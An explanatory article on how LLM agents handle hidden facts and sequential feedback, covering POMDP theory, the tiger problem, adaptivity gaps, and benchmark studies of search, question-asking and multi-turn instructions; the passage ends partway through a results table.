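# Partial observability and sequential feedback in tasks for LLM agents

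## How an agent acts when it cannot see everything

Under partial observability, facts that matter to a task stay hidden until someone acts to reveal them. A doctor who orders a blood test works under this condition, and so do many LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives a result, and chooses again. The results that arrive after each action and can guide the next one are called sequential feedback. Some benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, deliberately hide facts to test whether an agent can look for what it needs, plan ahead, and adjust as results come in.

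Many benchmarks involve neither partial observability nor sequential feedback, because they consist of static questions. The prompt contains every fact the model will get, and the model answers once. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this format as a prompt, a response and grading logic, and says it was the main way to evaluate earlier models.

A program crash can be presented as a static question or as an agent task. In the static question, someone pastes the code and the error message into the prompt and asks which line is at fault. In the agent task, a user reports that the program stops whenever it opens last month's sales file, and the agent has to find out why. The value that causes the crash may exist only in the computer's memory while the program runs and appear nowhere in the code, so the agent must act to see it. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*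 (2026) describes a typical set of tools for this. Its agents could run their own script on chosen inputs and read the output, or start a debugger, which halts a program at a chosen line so that the agent can inspect the variables. Suppose the agent suspects that a price is missing from the sales file. It prints the row and finds the price, but with a comma where the program expects a point. The agent should now check how the program reads numbers. If the price had been missing, it should have looked into where the file came from. A task has sequential dependence when, as here, the right next action depends on what earlier actions revealed.

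Questions on the same subject can belong to different kinds of task. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) describes a version in which the agent has to find the facts itself and can search for an article, look up a phrase in it and submit an answer. A task can also take many steps when nothing is hidden. In the block-stacking puzzles covered by the same survey, the agent moves one block at a time but can usually see all of them. Whether a task requires interaction is a separate question, for which there is a formal test.

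### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

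An agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a code repository, a website, a game or a simulated customer. Each tool call is an action, and its output is an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what the model can remember. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together, so the same model may score differently with a different harness.

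### The mathematical model

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is much older than language models. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the problem as one of control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. Operations researchers developed it further: *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, from 1973, uses the example of maintaining a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot observe directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, then connected this work to research on planning in artificial intelligence. Their definition has six parts:

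- a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a taken in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward, R(s, a), for taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations;
- observation probabilities, O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and the action. The agent never observes the state itself. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually discounting later rewards so that they count for somewhat less than earlier ones.

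Research on LLM agents has adopted this model with little change. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a POMDP and the agent's policy as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on the history. In the crash example, the state includes the contents of every file and the value of every variable, and an observation is the few lines that a command prints.

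Since the agent cannot see the state, the theory gives it a belief state: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the others. The last term, the overall chance of seeing o, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so an agent that has it could learn nothing more about the current state by reviewing its past actions and observations.

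### The tiger problem

The same 1998 paper contains a small example that researchers still use. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger placed at random.

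Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was and only the correction matters. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left raises it to

(0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average. The table leaves out the penalty for listening.

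| Sounds heard so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | about +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

After one sound, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but it still should not open a door, because a 15% chance of losing 100 points outweighs an 85% chance of gaining 10. An agent that tracked only the most likely state would miss this, because "the tiger is on the left" is the best guess after either one or two sounds from the left, even though the best action differs. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when the game continues indefinitely with discounted rewards, the optimal rule is to listen until one side leads by two sounds. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, the necessary lead grew to five.

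The example separates three demands that real tasks usually mix together. One is gathering information. An agent that opens a door immediately loses 45 points on average, but giving up two points to listen first can turn that loss into a gain. Printing the row before editing any code is the equivalent in the crash example.

Planning requires an agent to choose actions for what they make possible later. In the tiger problem, the right choice depends on how many moves remain. With one move left, the agent should open a door if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. With two moves left, it should never open a door first, because that restarts the game and leaves it with no information about the tiger's location for its final move. Planning also covers the decision to stop. An agent that listens until one side leads by two listens about 2.7 times per round on average and earns about 4 points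 per round, after subtracting the penalty for listening and without discounting. An agent that fixes the number of listens in advance can earn at most about 2.1, with five listens, because it often keeps listening after it has enough evidence and at other times has to choose while the evidence is still close.

Finally, the agent must revise its hypothesis as evidence arrives. If the first sound comes from the left and the next three from the right, the probability of a tiger on the left goes from 0.85 to 0.5, then 0.15, then 0.03. An agent that settled on "left" after the first sound would open the right-hand door and almost certainly meet the tiger, despite having heard three sounds from the right. Hypotheses in ordinary work are seldom as clear as a choice between two doors. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed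 professional developers and found that the developers often started from a vague theory of the fault and refined it as they gathered information, without ever stating a testable hypothesis.

Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that gain information from actions that change the world because, they argue, every action in general does both. A robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Running a faulty program may show where it crashes and also overwrite the file that caused the crash.

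### A text history in place of a belief state

An exact solution to the tiger problem is easy to find because the problem has only two states and its probabilities are known. Neither is true of a code repository or a customer's request. The exact method in the 1998 paper became impractical at around fifteen states and fifteen observations, and it needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance. *PABU* (2026) proposes a way to train agents to keep a compact summary of their progress. It notes that the workings of the environment and the ideal way of forming a belief are both unknown in practice. The belief state is therefore mainly a standard for judging an agent's behavior, and few LLM agents compute one.

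An LLM agent usually works from its history, written out as text in a prompt that grows with every step. In principle this loses nothing, because the belief can be computed from the history. But the model has to work out what the history implies each time it chooses an action, and the wording can influence the result. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, make this point about histories that differ as text but support the same belief. In the tiger problem, the observations "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, so an ideal agent would act identically after either. A language model may act differently because it receives two different prompts.

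A long task can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. The agent then works from this summary, which may leave out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time but matters in light of a later result.

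Chattopadhayay and Halder also ran a small experiment on whether an explicit belief helps. They had three versions of an agent play the tiger problem, all using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed. One version saw only the latest observation, another kept a note of its beliefs in its own words, and the third received the exact probabilities from a separate program. In 40 games, both versions without the exact probabilities always opened a door without listening first, and chose the safe one in 32 games. The version with the probabilities listened 1.45 times per game on average and chose the safe door in 38.

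This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. In a further 25 games, the version with exact probabilities succeeded in only 21, and its average return was negative. On a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 possible hidden states, the experiment found no clear difference between the average returns of the three versions. The experiment also lacked the most relevant comparison, an agent that keeps its full text history, as most LLM agents do.

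## When interaction beats the best single answer

One way to tell whether a task needs interaction is to compare the best possible agent with the best possible immediate answer. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe a Google Research study that rests on this comparison. The study mainly asks when a team of agents does better than a single agent, and the researchers first had to decide which tasks count as "agentic". Their paper appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it. In simplified notation, its test is

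(V_act − V_once) ÷ V_act > δ

V_act is the highest average success that any interactive policy can reach. V_once is the highest average success of any function that reads the task text and answers in a single pass, without acting. Both are averaged over task instances and chance events in the environment. The threshold δ can differ from task to task. If the best interactive policy solved 80% of the tasks and the best single-pass function solved 20%, (V_act − V_once) / V_act would be 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the policy's success depends on interaction.

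The formula works for success rates between 0 and 1 but not for scores that can be negative. In one round of the tiger problem, an agent that opens a door immediately loses 45 points on average, while the best interactive policy gains a few points. The formula gives a value of around 10 in this case. Adding 100 points to every outcome would bring the value to just under 0.5 without changing any decision in the game.

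### The three properties and the benchmark rules

The paper also lists three properties that it considers necessary for an agentic benchmark:

- Sequential interdependence (the same idea as sequential dependence): a policy that acts only once cannot score well.
- Partial observability: the agent has to acquire hidden facts by asking questions or using tools.
- Adaptive strategy formation: the agent must update its beliefs as new evidence comes in.

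GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) lack these properties, and the paper classes them as tests of static reasoning. In their shorter summary, Kim and Liu describe the first property as sustained multi-step interaction with an external environment. This is a weaker requirement, because a task can take many steps without sequential dependence.

The researchers then set rules for choosing benchmarks. Language models should do poorly when they answer at once, and a reasonable score should require several steps of interaction. Each run should be longer than three steps. The evaluation should also reward adaptive reasoning rather than recall of facts memorised in training. Because model families differ in what they know, the researchers report scores relative to a baseline. This makes the families easier to compare, but it cannot show whether a particular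 answer came from memory.

Step counts are weak evidence too. One of the study's benchmarks, PlanCraft, uses crafting recipes from the game Minecraft. An efficient run printed in the paper has only three turns: the agent looks up the recipe for a wall, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The paper notes that the agent can see its inventory throughout, so the recipe is the only hidden fact.

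The paper presents its three properties as building on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The checklist defines "agentic" much more broadly. It counts any benchmark whose tasks require multistep reasoning or executing commands, and it doesn't require hidden facts or actions that depend on earlier results. Its 17 agentic benchmarks therefore include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. A FrontierMath problem states every fact the solver needs, so it would fail the test of partial observability.

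Zhu and colleagues offer a standard for trusting benchmark scores. They call a task valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those that have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They also recommend reporting the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. If the ability is adapting to feedback, their standard implies a further comparison with an agent that gathers information but never adapts, which Kim and Liu's formula leaves out.

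### Two tasks and three solvers

Interaction can provide facts that the task text lacks, and it can let the solver use one fact to decide which to look for next. Comparing three solvers separates these two benefits. The first answers from the task text alone, the second chooses all its look-ups before reading any results, and the third reads each result before choosing the next look-up.

In Example A, a machine has one of eight equally likely faults, and the solver may run three yes/no tests before naming the fault. The faults can be numbered from 0 to 7 and written in binary, from 000 to 111. Each test can then reveal one digit: whether the fault number is at least 4, whether its middle digit is 1, and whether it is odd. A solver that guesses without testing is right 1/8 of the time, while one that runs these three tests is always right. It can choose all three tests before seeing any result,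 so reading the results one at a time gives it no advantage.

In Example B, each of eight closed boxes contains a word and a slip naming another box. The task text names the first box, the slip inside it names a second, and the slip in the second names a third. The solver must report the words in all three but may open only three boxes. The slip in the first box is equally likely to name any of the other seven. Every other slip is equally likely to name any of the six boxes other than the first box and the one containing the slip. The words come from a list too long for guessing to work.

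A solver that reads each slip before opening another box always succeeds, while one that must choose in advance opens the first box and guesses two others. Only one of the 21 possible pairs from the other seven boxes completes the chain, so the second solver succeeds with probability 1/21, or just under 5%.

| Measure | Example A: faults | Example B: boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Success when answering at once | 1/8 | about 0 |
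| Success with look-ups fixed in advance | 1 | 1/21 |
| Success when adapting | 1 | 1 |
| Value of Kim and Liu's formula | 0.875 | about 1 |
| Adaptive success divided by fixed success | 1 | 21 |

The formula gives both tasks high values, so both count as agentic at any threshold below 0.875. This is because it compares only two solvers, one that answers at once and one that adapts. Yet in Example A the whole benefit comes from having the test results, while in Example B almost all of it comes from getting the facts in sequence. A benchmark made of tasks like Example A could show a large difference between agents and single answers without testing whether an agent can change its plan.

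### What a look-up is worth

Decision theorists define a fact's value of information as the expected payoff of the best decision with the fact, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*. Suppose naming the right fault in Example A earns 1 point. The first test raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, so it is worth 1/8 of a point. The second raises the chance to 1/2 and is worth 1/4 of a point, and the third raises it to 1 and is worth 1/2 of a point. This holds whatever order the solver runs the tests in.

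Information gain measures the expected fall in uncertainty, regardless of what the solver later does with the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible states and the result is in bits. Eight equally likely faults have an entropy of 3 bits, and each of the three tests removes 1 bit. The statistician D. V. Lindley introduced this way of measuring experiments in 1956, drawing on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to inform a decision.

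The tiger problem shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the agent has heard one sound from the left and must open a door after listening once more. On average, the second sound lowers its uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.40 bits, but the expected result of opening a door stays at −6.5 points, and listening deducts one more point. If the sound comes from the left again, the agent opens the right-hand door, as it would have done anyway. If it comes from the right, the two sounds cancel out and both doors are equally bad. A second listen is worthwhile only if the agent may listen again afterwards.

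In Example B, the information gained from a box depends on what the solver already knows. Opening the fourth box first yields only 0.37 bits on average about which boxes form the chain, because its slip matters only if the first box points there. Once the solver knows that the first box points to the fourth, opening the fourth yields 2.6 bits. A solver that chooses its three boxes in advance gathers about 3.5 of the 5.4 bits needed to identify the chain, but succeeds less than 5% of the time. A benchmark that scored agents by information gain alone would make this solver look far better than it is.

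### The adaptivity gap

The last row of the table is called the adaptivity gap in stochastic optimisation, the mathematics of making good choices when outcomes depend on chance. It is the best result of an adaptive policy divided by the best result of a policy fixed in advance. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines it for policies that may take the same number of steps, which is the comparison made here. Elsewhere the term usually means the largest such ratio over a class of problems. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out that the gap is never below 1, because a fixed plan is an adaptive policy that ignores its observations. A gap close to 1 means that a fixed plan loses little, as in Example A.

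Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, studied the benefit of adaptivity in a packing problem. The solver knows each item's value but learns its size only when it puts the item in a bag of limited capacity. An adaptive solver can check the remaining space before choosing the next item, while a non-adaptive solver must decide in advance the order of the items and where to stop.

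The maximum gap depends on the problem's structure. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* considers problems with diminishing returns, where an item adds less value the more the solver already has. Their worst-case gap is e/(e − 1), about 1.58, so the best fixed plan gets at least 63% of the best adaptive result. Example B has the opposite structure, because two boxes of the chain are worth nothing without the third, and only the earlier slips reveal which box that is.

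For chains like this, the gap has no upper limit. With 100 boxes and a chain of five, a fixed choice of five boxes would succeed about once in 3.8 million attempts, while an adaptive solver would still always succeed. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) proves a related result for a less artificial kind of problem. Its adaptive solver moves down a branching tree, testing the onward branches at each fork and following one that is active. As the construction's size parameter L increases, the solver's expected value grows at least in proportion to L, while that of every fixed plan shrinks at least as fast as 1/L, so the ratio between them grows at least as fast as L².

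A solver that can look only a few times falls between a fixed plan and full adaptivity. Suppose the solver in Example B can stop to read only once. Its best approach is to open the first box and one other, read both slips, and then choose the last box. This works if the extra box is the second or third in the chain, which has a probability of 2/7. Success is therefore 6 times as likely as with the fixed plan, and full adaptivity makes it another 3.5 times as likely.

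Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, worked out such intermediate steps for a version of the packing problem in which overfilling the bag forfeits everything. They proved that a single look at the bag can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of at most 1 + ln 2, about 1.69, and that some cases reach this limit. With full adaptivity, the largest possible improvement is a factor somewhere between 2 and 8.47. They mention LLM agents as one reason to care about limited adaptivity, since every extra prompt and tool call costs money and takes time. They say the added benefit is "often small", but did not measure it. The benefit is large in Example B, where the final look raises the chance of success from 2/7 to certainty.

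The gap also depends on how many actions the solver may take. In Example B, a fixed choice of five boxes would succeed with probability 2/7. A solver allowed to open all eight would never need to adapt, but it would open eight boxes where an adaptive solver opens three. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) measures the gap by the effort needed to finish the task. It shows that, even in a class of problems with diminishing returns, the ratio of a fixed plan's effort to an adaptive plan's can grow at least in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of items to choose from. For benchmark designers, this means that a task may require adaptation under a tight limit on actions but not under a generous one. For example, an agent with enough actions to print every file in a small code repository does not have to work out which file to read next.

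### A lookup table as the single answer

A more basic problem with Kim and Liu's formula is that V_once is the best score of any single-pass function of the task text, including functions that nobody could have written without knowing the answers. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 versions of Example B, each with its own text, and the boxes for a given text always have the same contents. A table that pairs each text with its three words is a single-pass function, and it scores 100%. V_once then equals V_act, so the formula gives zero, and a task designed to require interaction does not count as agentic.

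Many benchmarks consist of fixed tasks like these. In their survey, Hartmann and Koller formally define a task instance as having one initial state, with each action in a given state leading to one particular next state. If the task text identifies the instance, it also identifies everything hidden from the agent.

The survey separates tasks in which the agent must answer a question from tasks in which it must change the world, for example by creating a playlist or repairing a program. For the second kind, the formula's result depends on what counts as a "single answer". If only text counts, no single answer can create the playlist, so every such task is agentic, even if nothing is hidden. If a complete list of actions also counts, and a program carries them out without checking the results, the lookup table works too, because the same actions from the same starting state always have the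 same effect.

The definition escapes the objection if the hidden state varies between runs while the task text stays the same. For a question with one right answer, the best single-pass score is then

V_once = average over task texts x of [ max over answers y of Pr(y is correct | x) ]

If each run of Example A draws a new fault at random, V_once is 1/8. No table or model can do better without running a test, however large or well trained it is. V_once depends on the number of variants and how likely each one is. If a text has only two equally likely variants, a table can score 1/2, and if one of the eight faults occurs in 70% of runs, always naming that fault scores 70%. Changing details that don't affect the answer, such as names or colours, doesn't change V_once.

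Randomising the answers is not enough to test adaptation. If Example B put new words in the boxes for every run but never changed the slips, the chain would always go through boxes one, four and seven. No single answer could supply the words, and Kim and Liu's formula would give a value of about 1. But a solver that had learned the route could open the same three boxes every time without reading a slip. To require sequential dependence, a designer has to vary the route as well, and can check the result by running an agent with a fixed plan alongside the one that answers at once.

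Another way to fix the definition is to limit what the single-pass solver may know, for instance by considering only models that finished training before the tasks were written. This excludes the lookup table. The limit matters in practice because of contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. A contaminated model partly resembles the lookup table, and its single-pass score rises even though the task hasn't changed.

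The study effectively uses a limit of this kind, since it includes tasks that currently require interaction. According to a footnote in the paper, whether a task is "agentic" depends on what current models can do. One example is GSM8K, which could become agentic if solvers were given a calculator, although current models do not need one. Another is SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair real faults in open-source software and may become solvable in a single pass as models improve.

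With this concession, the label applies to a task together with a group of models. It also differs from the formula, which compares the best possible policies, while researchers can only measure the ones they have. A better model might succeed in a single shot where the tested models did poorly. The best interactive policy may also be much better than any agent in the study, so the measured value can be too high or too low.

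The concession affects some tasks more than others. In SWE-bench, the code and the fault are set before the agent starts. A stronger model might infer the repair from the description of the fault, or from its training data if that included the project. In Example A with a newly drawn fault, the text contains no clue to which of the eight faults was chosen, so even a future model that answers at once would be right only one time in eight.

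## Experiments that give or withhold the facts

Researchers can measure how hiding facts affects a model's performance by giving it the same problem twice. In the full-information condition, the prompt contains every fact the solution needs. In the other condition, the model starts with only the question and has to get the facts by searching, running tests or asking someone. The grading is the same in both conditions, so the drop in score estimates the effect of having to find the facts.

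The full-information score, unlike the single-pass score in Kim and Liu's formula, shows how much of a model's failure comes from ordinary difficulty with the problem and would remain even if the model had all the facts.

A model's score can drop for several reasons when facts are withheld. The model may answer without looking for anything, look in the wrong places, or find a fact and then fail to use it. To tell these failures apart, researchers also have to record the model's queries and the information they returned.

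### Arithmetic with the premises in a database

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and gives the agent only the question, leaving it to find the premises with a search tool. A language model turned each premise into a document, such as a receipt or a price label. One question is how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. The quantities, prices and discounts are in six of the database's 32,315 documents. A search returns five documents at a time, and the agent can page through up to 100 results per query.

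The problems are easy when the right documents are in the prompt, because the researchers kept only those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve that way. The table shows results for the search condition on a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5 scored about 33 percentage points lower when it had to search, and DeepSeek-V3 about 80 points lower, so both must have scored close to 100% when given the documents. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

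| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per task | Tasks in which it found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% |

DeepSeek-V3 mostly did not search, averaging less than one tool call per task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after about three. The two best models kept searching but still missed at least one document in almost half of the tasks, often because of how they worded a query. In the Kelly and Becky task, o3 searched for a "ledger" and missed the record of Becky's discount, then found it two searches later with plainer words.

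A further experiment suggests that models also failed partly because they did not use their search results. Zhu and colleagues told some models to continue searching whenever they tried to stop. With this instruction, Kimi K2 made 25 tool calls per task and found every document in 44% of tasks, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick found every document about twice as often as before, but its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%. The repeated instruction may have confused the models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

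GPT-5 answered at least 15% of the tasks correctly without finding all the documents. It may have inferred a missing premise from the others or memorized the original problem, since GSM8K has been public for years. If memorization helped, the effect of having to search is larger than the 33-point drop.

The drop in score when a model has to search for the facts depends on the database as well as the model. With one-sixteenth of the documents, o3's score rose from 68% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 62%, although the arithmetic was just as hard.

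### Planning with facts that only a person knows

The more recent *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on harder problems. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows what the records leave out. In one task, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40 according to the records, but today it has to be back by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns the new time if it asks when vehicle 1 has to return, but learns nothing if it asks "any other constraints?"

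The researchers use a solver, a program that calculates the best possible plan, to score what the agent submits. A plan that nobody could carry out under today's conditions has a loss of 1. For any other plan,

loss = min(1, |value of the plan − value of the best plan| ÷ |value of the best plan|),

where "value" is the quantity the task asks the agent to minimise or maximise, such as distance or profit. The best plan has a loss of 0.

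Each model attempted every task in an interactive condition, where it had to question the operator, and in an "all-info" condition, where it received every hidden fact at the start. The asking gap is the difference between the losses in the two conditions. The interactive loss comes only from the first plan, which the agent submits before it receives any feedback.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, interactive | Loss, all-info | Asking gap | First plans that could not be carried out |
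|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 98% |

In the all-info condition, only 5% to 28% of plans were impossible to carry out. The contrast is clearest on the eight easiest tasks, where the records list six or seven candidate plans and the agent has to pick one. Every model made the best choice every time when it had all the facts, but without them the average loss ranged from 0.18 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.89 for GLM-5.3 Flash.

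GLM-5.3 Flash lost points because it asked almost no questions, even though every agent was instructed to ask before planning. The other three agents asked questions, but did so poorly. GPT-6.1 Sol had learned 52% of the facts that affect the best plan when it submitted its first plan. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked an average of 11 questions and learned 37% of these facts. The study provides less evidence on whether agents use the replies they get. The all-info results show that they can usually plan from a written list of facts, but they may overlook a fact more easily when it comes up in conversation.

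The asking gap favors models that plan badly even with all the facts, because loss cannot exceed 1 and theirs has less room to rise. This misleadingly makes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash look slightly better at asking than GPT-6.1 Sol. If quality is 1 minus loss, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a quality of 0.74 with all the facts and lost 76% of it in the interactive condition, while GPT-6.1 Sol lost 59%. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 78% and GLM-5.3 Flash lost 98%.

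### The full-brief control

In the all-info condition, the agent does not need to ask for facts, but it also has no operator to talk to and cannot revise its plan. In the interactive condition, it can revise a rejected plan twice. Any of these differences might affect the score, so Tang and colleagues added a full-brief condition, in which the operator states every hidden fact in the first message and then accepts or rejects plans as usual.

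This control used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 24 smaller tasks, with two simulated operators. In the interactive condition, 14 first plans were infeasible with one operator and 16 with the other. With a full brief, the numbers were 2 and 1. Both conditions include an operator and the same chances to revise, so neither feature can explain the difference.

The control also shows why the final plan is a poor measure of question-asking. After revisions, the number of plans in the interactive condition that could not be carried out fell to 3 or 4 out of 24, close to the full-brief result. The agent learns from a rejection that it has missed something, and often which part of the plan is faulty. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 by revising rejected plans, while asking almost no questions. A benchmark that reported only final success would credit it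 for these repairs.

Some differences remain between the two conditions. The interactive agent was told that only its first plan would count, while the full-brief agent was told that it had three attempts. Interactive transcripts are longer because they contain four or five questions and their answers. The control covers one model and one run per task, so it supports the main finding but doesn't give a precise estimate of the size of the effect.

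A simulated operator can also introduce error because it may not answer as a person would. To check this, the researchers had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, people withheld the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary language model playing the operator withheld it in 7%. People's answers were also shorter. The researchers then built a second simulated operator to imitate the human replies, and it withheld the fact in 48%. Whether the agent had to ask for facts still affected its first plans more than who answered. With human operators, 33% of first plans could not be carried out in the interactive condition, compared with 6% with a full brief. With the ordinary simulated operator, the figures were 48% and 3%.

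### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In the experiments described so far, agents had to work out what to look for. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) removed most of that burden in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he can make in an hour, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. The model has to wait for the facts and combine them, but it receives them even if it asks for nothing.

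The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their full-instruction score when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message.

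The models also became far less consistent. The researchers compared the best runs (90th percentile) and worst runs (10th percentile) of each instruction. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then held on to their first attempt as new facts arrived. Early answers were also common in a related experiment with split questions and document retrieval, where *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) counted 44% of replies as attempts to answer and 41% as requests for clarification.

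Most of the loss therefore came from poor use of the replies. Part of it seems to come from having the earlier conversation in the transcript. In one variant, the user ended the conversation by repeating every fact in a single message, so the model had them all together just before its last answer. GPT-4o scored 91% with the list, 59% with separate messages and 77% with the final repetition. Repeating the facts recovered just over half of the loss, and the remaining 14 points cannot be due to missing facts.

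Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. To check whether the scores rose because the transcript was shorter, they took a smaller sample and repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original replies. In that sample, scores rose by 6.8 points with the long placeholder and 6.9 with the short one, so length made almost no difference.

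They then looked at 237 conversations in which the split instruction had clearly hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, which raised the chance that at least one replacement would help. An early mistake can ruin a later answer, but the small average gain suggests that a model's own replies explain only part of the loss.

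The scoring rules in the 2025 study probably favoured the models when instructions were split. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, a conversation ended in success as soon as the model answered correctly, so a split instruction allowed several attempts and a complete one allowed only one. The simulated user was mostly reliable, and a manual check found errors that hurt the tested model in under 2% of conversations. Real users may not reveal facts one by one, though, and the researchers describe the simulation as a way to study models, not users. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested for this.

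### The same test on newer models

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 414 of these tasks in September. They mainly study users who change their requests, but one condition only splits the instruction. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 92% with the complete instruction to 55% with the split one. The eight include some small and older models. The four newest commercial systems scored as follows, with the complete instruction first.

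| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 77% |
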